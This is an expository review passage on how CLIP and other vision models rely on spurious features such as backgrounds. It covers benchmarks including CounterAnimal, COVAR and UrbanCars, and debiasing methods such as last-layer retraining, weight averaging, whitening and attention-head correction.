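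In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested the role of the background by removing it. They used a segmentation program to outline the objects in each photo, replaced everything outside one object with grey, cropped around that object and gave the enlarged result to CLIP. If backgrounds caused the whole gap between the common and counter groups, the gap should have disappeared.

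Cropping shrank the gap from 15.0 to 8.5 points for a CLIP ViT-L/14. It also removes most differences in the animal's size, so background and size together seem to explain a little under half of the gap. For two models trained on filtered data, the gap hardly changed, staying at about ten points for the DataComp ViT-L/14 and six for the DFN-5B ViT-H/14. The counter photos must be harder for these two models mainly for other reasons.

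To identify the animal, the researchers picked the outlined object to which CLIP gave the highest probability of the correct label. This could favour a patch of background that hints at the label, but picking an object without using the label gave a similar gap of 8.8 points, so the method probably didn't distort the result much. They also report that the gap for AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP, fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, because AlphaCLIP's input includes the background as well as the outline.

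*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) attributes even less to backgrounds. Its method groups image patches with similar representations into regions, then hides one region at a time by blocking the model's attention to it and measures how much the similarity between the image and the predicted class falls. An error counts as background-driven if the most important regions lie mainly outside the object. For errors where those regions lie mainly on the object, the language model GPT-4o judged whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do.

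A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common photos and 46.6% of the counter photos, a gap of 14.5 points. Only 6.23% of the errors on common photos and 7.26% of those on counter photos were background-driven. That works out to 2.0% of all common photos and 3.4% of all counter photos, so these errors would explain only 1.4 points of the gap. Confusions between similar classes made up 60.4% of all errors.

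This probably underestimates the role of backgrounds, because the absence of a helpful background can also cause errors. Suppose a jaguar's appearance gives a similarity of 0.25 to "jaguar" and 0.26 to "cheetah", and a water background adds 0.02 to "jaguar". CLIP then classifies the jaguar correctly in water but as a cheetah in a tree. The important regions for "cheetah" all lie on the animal, so the method would count the error as confusion between similar classes, even though the change of background caused it. Rubinstein and colleagues' test doesn't have this problem, because it removes the background from both groups.

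Waterbirds gives cleaner evidence that zero-shot CLIP uses backgrounds, because its images were not chosen based on CLIP's errors. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), an OpenAI model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. Rubinstein and colleagues used the birds' true outlines to remove the backgrounds from the same dataset, which raised the worst-group accuracy of a ViT-L/14 from 83.6% to 96.7%.

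### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built a test, COVAR, to vary one property at a time. They took 50 photos from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds, such as beaches and kitchens. Each of the 33,000 resulting images also has 11 altered versions, which change properties such as the object's size, the viewpoint or the orientation, for a total of 396,000 images.

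Changing the background lowered the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photos. The loss ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Changing the size and viewpoint as well lowered accuracy further. The table gives the accuracy of three zero-shot models.

| Images | ViT-B/32, OpenAI data | ViT-B/16, OpenAI data | ViT-H/14 (378 pixels), DFN-5B |
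|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 47.9% | 52.2% | 65.2% |
| Also mirrored left to right | 48.0% | 52.3% | 65.4% |
| Also rotated | 30.1% | 42.6% | 61.7% |
| Also upside down | 26.8% | 35.2% | 55.0% |
| Also a different viewpoint | 21.8% | 26.1% | 36.7% |
| Also a different object size | 22.1% | 25.0% | 39.3% |

Fine-tuned CLIP models with the ViT-B/32 architecture had substantial effective robustness to the flip shift. Without fine-tuning, a CLIP model with this architecture loses 21 points when COVAR's images are turned upside down. CLIP is therefore still sensitive to orientation, and its advantage on flips means only that other networks do even worse. The loss is also evidence against Anis and colleagues' suggestion that CLIP's representations no longer encode such alterations.

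Changing the object's size raised the share of background-driven errors from 15.6% to 33.9% for the ViT-B/16. Size and background therefore partly overlap as explanations, because a small animal leaves more of the image for the background to fill and gives the model less detail to use. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that filtered training data reduces reliance on backgrounds, but their results are mixed. After the size change, the background-driven share for a ViT-B/32 was 50.7% with DataComp-1B and 38.2% with OpenAI's data.

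COVAR also supports the objection to their way of counting errors. The ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8% of the images with new backgrounds, and 15.6% of those errors (7.5% of the images) were background-driven. Yet accuracy fell by 24 points, even though in principle only the background had changed. Either the method misses most of the background's effect, or the editing model also damaged the objects, or both. Without a comparison to ImageNet models, COVAR can't show whether CLIP is unusually sensitive to any of these changes.

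### UrbanCars and 194 models

The largest study of zero-shot models, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), examines whether scale helps. It covers 194 public models, including CLIP, SigLIP and similar designs, that range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It measures accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two tests of spurious features, the hair-colour task in CelebA and UrbanCars, which comes from the researchers who made ImageNet-W.

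Each UrbanCars image shows a car pasted onto a background next to a second object. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. The background can be urban or rural, and so can the second object, which might be a traffic light or a cow. Combined with the two car types, this gives eight groups. Accuracy is often lowest in a group where both the background and the object match the other car type. The zero-shot models were not trained on UrbanCars, so they could only use associations learned from web data, such as one between pickups and farmland.

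The first two rows of the table give rank correlations across all the models. A value of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order by size and by accuracy, and 0 would mean no relation between the two rankings. These correlations reflect more than size, because larger models often also have newer training data and finer patches. The last two rows come from 26 comparisons between models that differ in size but have the same model family, training data, image resolution and patch size.

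| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
| Comparisons with a gain / a loss | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

Larger models almost always did better on ImageNet but showed no similar benefit on UrbanCars. Their average loss of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is only weak evidence that size does harm. The individual changes range from −48 to +35 points, so even if the comparisons were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. The average loss also depends on the nine comparisons between SigLIP or SigLIP 2 models, which average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5.

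Such large swings suggest that UrbanCars measures something besides reliance on backgrounds. When there are only two possible answers, a model may favour one of them. A model that ignores backgrounds but calls 70% of pickups urban will have a worst-group accuracy of 30% or less. Several models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, and the wording of the descriptions can easily cause this kind of preference. Sarridis and colleagues used phrases like "a photo of a pickup car", and OpenAI's models averaged 48.7%. Rubinstein and colleagues compared each image with the names of specific car models, then sorted those names into urban and country. With this method, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 reached 87.2% and its ResNet-50 reached 64.8%.

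Sarridis and colleagues repeated their analysis with 80 phrasings. The correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is small but no longer negligible with 194 models. The correlation between the amount of data and accuracy remained stronger, rising from 0.41 to 0.49.

Accuracy within the groups shows the same pattern. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when the background and second object both matched the car, but at only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The amount of data correlated with accuracy about equally in the two cases (0.53 and 0.54). Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is right.

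These results seem to contradict CounterAnimal, where larger models did better and more data made little difference. Both studies tested several ViT models trained on LAION-2B, but the models rank differently in the two tests, as three of them show.

| Model | CounterAnimal, counter group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 66.3% | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 73.1% | 48.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 77.0% | 78.4% |

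CounterAnimal requires fine distinctions among 1,000 classes, so a larger model can score higher by recognising animals better as well as by ignoring backgrounds. Telling a sedan from a pickup is much easier, so the prompt wording and the surroundings can affect the score more. Neither test isolates resistance to spurious features, and a good result on one is a poor predictor of the result on the other.

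### Filtered data and smaller patches

Sarridis and colleagues also compare training datasets. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. They attribute this 25-point gap to filtering alone, but the averages cover different models and are not adjusted for other differences between them. DFNDR-2B is used to train MobileCLIP2, a family of small models that had the highest average of any family on UrbanCars, so the architecture may have contributed. The training signals from other models that DFNDR-2B adds to its filtered pairs may also have contributed.

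Other pairs of datasets show a smaller benefit from filtering, or none. Models trained on DFN-2B, which uses similar filtering without the added signals, averaged 62.8%, compared with 62.2% for those trained on the much more loosely filtered LAION-2B. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0%, although the DataComp-1B models scored 23 points higher on ImageNet. Sarridis and colleagues also made seven matched comparisons, in which models trained on larger and filtered datasets tended to do better. But filtering improves general accuracy more reliably than it improves robustness to these cues.

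The evidence that smaller patches help is more consistent. In seven matched pairs, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 6.8 points lower on average with 32-pixel patches than with 16-pixel ones, and it was lower in six of the pairs. On CounterAnimal, accuracy dropped by 23.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 16.5 points for its ViT-B/16. This is a reason for caution about Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used only ViT-B/32, though it doesn't show that smaller patches would help against a tint covering the whole image. On CelebA, where a face fills most of the picture, larger patches did slightly better on average.

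### Ambiguous words and writing in images

*From What to How* found that backgrounds are only one source of error for zero-shot CLIP. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of CLIP's representations as a sum of a few components from a dictionary of 30,000. Many components correspond to something recognisable, such as a kind of object or the presence of a caption. The researchers then estimated how much each component contributed to the similarity between an image and a class name.

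To find failures, they looked at images that CLIP matched strongly to the wrong class. They flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for true images of that class, and checked the flagged components by hand. They found 76 cases of ambiguous words, 78 of compound nouns, 21 of writing in the image and 57 of spurious correlations. For example, CLIP can match the compound noun "Egyptian cat" to images of other Egyptian things.

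The researchers then tested how well CLIP separated true images of a class from these misleading ones. Longer class descriptions raised the AUC by 0.135 for ambiguous words, but left it unchanged for spurious correlations. A longer description can clarify which kind of crane the user means, but evidently doesn't stop the model from relying on the background.

The study found that text descriptions resist spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do, but its test has the opposite selection problem to CounterAnimal. The spurious cases include 50 artefacts that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet, and only the linear classifiers were trained on ImageNet's images. Each test therefore measures biases that one of the two kinds of model had more opportunity to learn.

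In the same study, bias strongly affected the labels that melanoma classifiers assigned. Adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. In a clinic, such errors on melanomas would mean missed cancers.

### A bias in another dataset

These zero-shot tests measure only the biases that a model acquired during pre-training, so they neither confirm nor refute the finding that pre-training hardly protects a model against a spurious tint in its fine-tuning data. In the ColoredCOCO experiment, for example, CLIP's zero-shot predictions barely depended on the background colours, but after fine-tuning they nearly always followed them. Conversely, a large drop on CounterAnimal wouldn't show that CLIP learns new shortcuts quickly.

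It is also unclear whether the unusual images are in-support or out-of-support. For a zero-shot model, the only training distribution is the web data. If LAION contained 10,000 photos of polar bears and 5% of them showed grass, the training data would have included 500 counterexamples, and the model's errors on bears on grass would be failures under an in-support shift. If only two of the photos showed grass, the shift would be nearly out-of-support. Wang and colleagues didn't count such photos in LAION, and outsiders can't count them in OpenAI's unpublished data.

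Cohen-Wang and colleagues' version of effective robustness doesn't apply to zero-shot CLIP, because a zero-shot model has no separate reference data on which to train a baseline. Zero-shot CLIP and an ImageNet model also differ in their training images, labels and amount of data, so comparing them can't isolate what pre-training adds.

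## Experiments that combine pre-training with bias removal

If pre-training helps with new kinds of input but not with biased training data, a method that removes bias should correct errors that pre-training does not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this prediction on satellite images and on small tinted photos. They also replaced a large biased dataset with 64 carefully chosen images. Other researchers have developed ways to remove biases from pre-trained models, some of which don't require anyone to identify the bias first.

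### Retraining the last layer

For the satellite images, the bias-removal method was Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. DFR exploits the fact that a network that relies on backgrounds has often learned to recognise the objects too, so it may be enough to change how the last layer weights the features. The original version has four steps:

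1. Train the network on the full, biased training set in the usual way.
2. Take a separate set of images with group labels, such as the validation set. Keep every image in the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
3. Discard the network's last layer and fit a new one to this balanced subset by logistic regression, leaving all other weights unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are ten new layers, and average their weights.

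CelebA's validation set has 19,867 faces, but only 182 of them are blond men, so each balanced subset has 4 × 182 = 728 faces.

Balancing makes the spurious feature useless for predicting the label. In the earlier Waterbirds example, the background had a log-odds weight of 2.94. In a balanced subset, the background matches the label half the time, so its weight is ln 1, or zero.

With a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both, because the new layer no longer relies on a spurious feature that usually predicts the label.

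DFR can only reweight features that the network has already learned. It works poorly when the spurious feature predicts every label and is much simpler than the object, such as a handwritten digit above each photo that indicates whether it shows a car or a truck. Pre-training can help by supplying better features. This would explain why Izmailov and colleagues' randomly initialised networks did poorly on Waterbirds even when the last layer was trained on balanced data.

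DFR also does little to improve recognition of objects in new visual styles. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet model on objects pasted onto random backgrounds made the model significantly better at recognising objects on unusual backgrounds, but only slightly better on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R.

### Satellite images from later years

WILDS-FMoW contains satellite images from different regions of the world. The reference images date from 2002 to 2012 and the shifted ones from 2016 and 2017. Models usually do worse on regions with few training images, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the later images in the region where it was lowest. To score well, a model must handle the later years and work in every region.

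The pre-trained model was a CLIP ResNet-50 with LP-FT, and the baseline was 100 ResNet-50s trained from scratch on between 25% and 100% of the reference data. The experiments used a version of DFR that weights the images instead of drawing balanced subsets. If one region had 100 images and another had 900, each image from the first would count nine times as much as each image from the second.

Pre-training and DFR each gave some effective robustness, and the two together gave the most. To find out whether they fixed the same errors, the researchers ran 64 trials and listed the test images that each method "corrected", meaning that the baseline often got them wrong and the model with the method usually got them right. Using many trials reduces the influence of chance, since retraining with a different random seed also changes some predictions. Pre-training and DFR corrected mostly different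 images, and the combination corrected most of the images on both lists.

This is good evidence that the two methods have different benefits, but it doesn't show what those benefits are. Two methods that each corrected a random 10% of the baseline's errors would share only 1% of them, so a small overlap doesn't prove that pre-training helped with later years and DFR with neglected regions. Sorting the corrected images by region and by how much they differ from earlier images would test this. The lists also omit any new errors a method introduced, which matters for DFR because DFR can lower average accuracy.

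Two details of the set-up make it harder to separate the effects of pre-training and bias removal. DFR's last layer was trained on a validation set from outside the reference distribution, so it may have adapted to the shift as well as to the regions. CLIP's ResNet-50 also differs somewhat from the baseline's standard ResNet-50, so its design may explain part of the apparent benefit of pre-training.

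### Tinted photos with a black border

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also built a shift from CIFAR-10 in which they controlled both problems. In the reference data, 80% of the images had a tint specific to their class and the other 20% had a random tint. All the test images had random tints, plus a six-pixel black border that no training image had. The border enlarged the images from 32 × 32 pixels to 44 × 44, so the photo filled only 53% of the area.

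The researchers compared pre-training (again a CLIP ResNet-50 with LP-FT), "balancing", and both together. Balancing means giving every training image a random tint, so that the tint is independent of the class. This is an ideal form of bias removal, possible here only because the researchers had added the tints themselves.

Pre-training and balancing each gave some effective robustness. Together they gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness. This is possible because the baseline rises with reference accuracy, so a model can classify more of the shifted images correctly and yet exceed the baseline by less. A developer would normally care more about accuracy on the shifted images.

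The images corrected by pre-training and by balancing overlapped more than those corrected by pre-training and by DFR had on the satellite data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because every test image posed both problems at once. If a tint and a border together cause a model to narrowly misclassify an image, handling either one may be enough to correct the prediction. Many images were still corrected by only one of the two methods, and the combination again corrected most of the images that either method did.

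### Sixty-four portraits

Another way to remove bias is to build a better dataset. Doing this for all of CelebA's 162,770 training faces would be expensive, but if pre-training helps a model extrapolate, a small dataset with little variety might be enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the hair-colour task with 64 images, all of women.

Half of the images were original CelebA portraits, and the other half were copies in which the researchers had changed blond hair to non-blond or the reverse. Each woman appeared once in each class, so her age, hairstyle and surroundings could not predict the label.

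The researchers changed the hair with InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written instructions. Asking for blond hair worked well, but asking for "non-blond" hair gave inconsistent results, so they asked for brown or black hair at random instead. The model also tended to alter other features, such as skin tone and eye colour, so they used a mask of the hair pixels to keep only the edits to the hair. They blurred the mask's edge to blend the edited hair into the original photo.

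A CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on the 64 images had high accuracy and effective robustness, whereas the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the curated images were also robust but less accurate, even with many more images. So the curated data removed most of the reliance on gender, and pre-training allowed the model to reach high accuracy with few images.

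The figure of 64 slightly understates the data involved. The results are averages over 64 sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images, and the researchers chose the training settings by averaging over 32 such sets. A developer with only 64 labelled images would need another way to choose them.

### From women to men

The curated dataset contained no men, so gender never varied. By analogy with Theorem 4.1, fine-tuning should then preserve whatever link the model already had between gender and hair colour. This is safe only if the pre-trained model does not link the two strongly. Otherwise the bias can survive fine-tuning, as it did in Salman and colleagues' network, which still tended to classify men as old after fine-tuning on women alone.

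CLIP seems to be a better starting point for classifying hair colour. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (*Debiasing CLIP*, 2025) left CelebA out of their tests because zero-shot CLIP showed no significant gender bias on it. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned CLIP model was also more accurate on men than would be expected of a network trained from scratch with the same accuracy on women.

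A simpler dataset had equal numbers of blond and non-blond women and no edited images. CLIP models fine-tuned on 64 of these images were also accurate and robust, though the edited pairs were more effective.

The success of this simpler version suggests that balancing the classes provides part of the benefit. If a man's shade of hair is ten times as common among blond people as among others, he has only a 17% chance of being blond at CelebA's frequencies. The chance rises to 10/11, or 91%, if half the people are blond and gender is ignored. Balancing the classes therefore makes a model more likely to answer "blond", which helps it recognize blond men it would otherwise miss. Fine-tuning CLIP on a class-balanced sample of CelebA that still included men would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

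### Averaging weights with the zero-shot model

Some methods, including LP-FT and starting from zero-shot weights, prepare the model before full fine-tuning to try to preserve what it already does well. Neither of these two gave higher effective robustness than ordinary full fine-tuning on the spurious tint or the label shift.

A method known as WiSE-FT intervenes after fine-tuning instead. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) describes it as a mixture of two sets of weights,

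θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₀ are the zero-shot model's weights, θ₁ are the fine-tuned model's, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. But a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version are close enough that accuracy stays high all the way between them. The averaged model also takes no more computation to run than a single model, whereas averaging two models' answers means running both.

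Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such averaging to help even against dataset biases, because the zero-shot model was not trained on the biased data. They did not test it on their tinted images, but the logistic regression with a spurious tint shows how it could work. Suppose the zero-shot model has a weight of ln 4 for shape and zero for tint, and fine-tuning raises the tint weight to ln 9 without changing the shape weight. The averaged model has a tint weight of α ln 9, which is smaller than the shape weight if α is below ln 4/ln 9, or 0.63. Its predictions then depend only on the shape, and it scores 80% whether or not the tint is informative. With a larger α, its predictions depend only on the tint, and it scores 90% on the reference data and 50% when the tint is random.

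In this example, a developer who chose α by reference accuracy would pick a value above 0.63 and lose the protection. Averaging requires no knowledge of the bias, but choosing a good α may require some images in which the spurious feature is uninformative. The averaged model also keeps part of any bias that the zero-shot model learned from the web.

### Whitening the features

Linear classifiers trained on frozen features can also rely on spurious features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, attribute part of this reliance to the scale of the features. Training usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours features with large values because they need only small weights to influence the score. If the background feature is five times as large as the bird feature, it can have the same influence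 with a fifth of the weight and 1/25 of the penalty.

Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and all vary equally, which removes this advantage. Holstege and colleagues derive a formula for how whitening changes the weights in a simple model that also has many irrelevant noise features. In one of their simulations, the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the core feature, which is nearly always right. The formula gives a weight of 0.973 for the core feature and 0.0042 for the spurious one. Multiplying the spurious weight by five to account for the feature's size still leaves the spurious feature with only about 2% of the core feature's influence.

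On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier by 13.5 points. The classifier used features from a ResNet-50 already fine-tuned on the biased data. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no clear difference on a language task. Combining it with DFR improved the results further on Waterbirds, but not clearly on the other two datasets. The experiments covered ResNets, a vision transformer and language models, but not CLIP.

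Whitening cannot help if the data determine a single best classifier. When the loss for logistic regression without a penalty has a unique minimum, the model makes the same predictions before and after whitening, because the weights adjust to cancel the rescaling. In the earlier spurious-tint example, the model would still rely on the tint. Whitening can help when several classifiers fit the training data about equally well, but only if the features that vary most are the spurious ones. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't always.

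### Correcting attention heads

Yeo and colleagues remove biases from CLIP without training it further. A CLIP vision transformer has many attention heads, each of which combines information from different parts of the image. The final representation is a sum of contributions from these heads and a few other components, so one can calculate how strongly each head favours one class description over another.

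To find the heads responsible for a bias, the researchers take images whose background conflicts with the bird and compare CLIP's errors with its correct answers. Heads that matter more in the errors probably respond to the background, and those that matter more in the correct answers probably respond to the bird. The researchers replace each background head's output with its average over the dataset, so it no longer differs between images. They then strengthen the bird heads, guided by GPT-4o's descriptions of how the two kinds of bird differ.

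The table shows results for three sizes of CLIP. In the "predicted groups" column, the method used CLIP's predictions of the backgrounds instead of human labels.

| Model | Waterbirds worst group, before | After, true groups | After, predicted groups | CounterAnimal counter group, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 73.3% | 61.8% | 54.8% | 55.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5% | 74.6% | 75.5% | 66.1% | 66.3% |
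| ViT-H/14 | 50.3% | 71.3% | 73.7% | 72.7% | 73.8% |

The gains on CounterAnimal are small, perhaps because Yeo and colleagues reused the background heads they had found on Waterbirds. Backgrounds also explain only part of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal, so even a perfect correction for backgrounds would leave many errors.

Correcting CLIP's attention heads can be combined with training on biased data. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on ViT-B/16 features had a worst-group accuracy of 35.2% on Waterbirds, lower than zero-shot CLIP. Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second classifier with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong, reached 72.3%. Adding the correction raised this to 86.4%. JTT targets bias in the task's data, while the correction targets associations already present in CLIP, which may be why the two work well together.

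### Biases that nobody has named

Developers often don't know which spurious features their data contain, so some methods use a language model to guess them, then remove the corresponding directions from CLIP's representations. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) found that this can do more harm than good. They tested it on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a second object predict the type of car.

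A linear classifier on CLIP's unaltered features scored 38.7% on the worst of the groups in which both cues were misleading. The same kind of classifier scored 3.2%, 8.1% and 11.3% with three methods that use a language model to predict the biases, partly because of wrong predictions. A language model can predict that pickups often appear in the countryside, but it has no information about which objects the dataset's creators pasted next to them.

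Even when Mertia and colleagues supplied the two true cues, the two methods they retested reached only 17.7% and 21.0%. The directions for the two cues overlapped considerably, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one direction can therefore leave part of the other cue for the classifier to use, and removing several can delete information about the cars.

Mertia and colleagues' own method uses only class labels and the similarity between images. It selects pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have very similar CLIP representations. On UrbanCars, 986 of the 16 million possible pairs met the similarity threshold. Of these, 94.8% shared a background type, a type of second object or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. The method then learns a linear transformation that pushes such pairs apart and pulls together dissimilar images of the same class.

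This raised the worst-group score from 38.7% to 81.2% and overall accuracy from 81.2% to 90.6%. The worst group probably contains only 62 images, since its single-run scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 62, but a gain of 42 points is far too large to be due to chance. On Waterbirds the gain was smaller, from 73.7% to 80.0%.

The method needs some counterexamples in the training data. If two cars of different types share a background, one of them must go against the usual correlation. If every urban car were in a city and every country car in the countryside, no such pairs would exist.

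Zero-shot results on UrbanCars are a poor baseline for judging these methods. In Mertia and colleagues' tests, a zero-shot ViT-L/14 scored 50% overall and 0% on the worst group, which suggests that it gave nearly the same answer for every image. Some models in Sarridis and colleagues' tests probably also gave one answer too often. A method could therefore appear to remove a bias when it has only corrected this tendency.

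Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, also look for unknown biases, but they compare several models' representations of the same data, because a bias that is hard to detect in one model's representations may be obvious in another's. Their method improved worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks that include images, language, speech and medical scans.

### Information required in advance

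The methods differ in how much a developer must know before using them.

| Method | Group labels | Knowledge of the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | For a validation set | Needed to define the groups |
| Random tinting | None | Needed, along with a way to randomise the feature |
| Edited pairs of portraits | None | Not needed, but one must be able to edit the class feature |
| WiSE-FT | None | Not needed |
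| Whitening | None | Not needed |
| Correction of attention heads | For a validation set, or predicted by CLIP | Needed |
| Removing directions that a language model names | None | The language model has to guess it |
| Mertia and colleagues' transformation | None | Not needed |

Unlike the first two methods, edited pairs balance every visible property other than hair, including any that nobody has thought of, because only the hair changes within each pair.

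The table covers only the methods themselves, but most also have settings to choose. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* points out that virtually all work on spurious features uses group labels to choose these settings, even when the training does not use them. It argues that developers who have such labels should also train on them. When Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on its own, they avoided group labels by choosing the strength of the penalty based on accuracy averaged equally over the classes.
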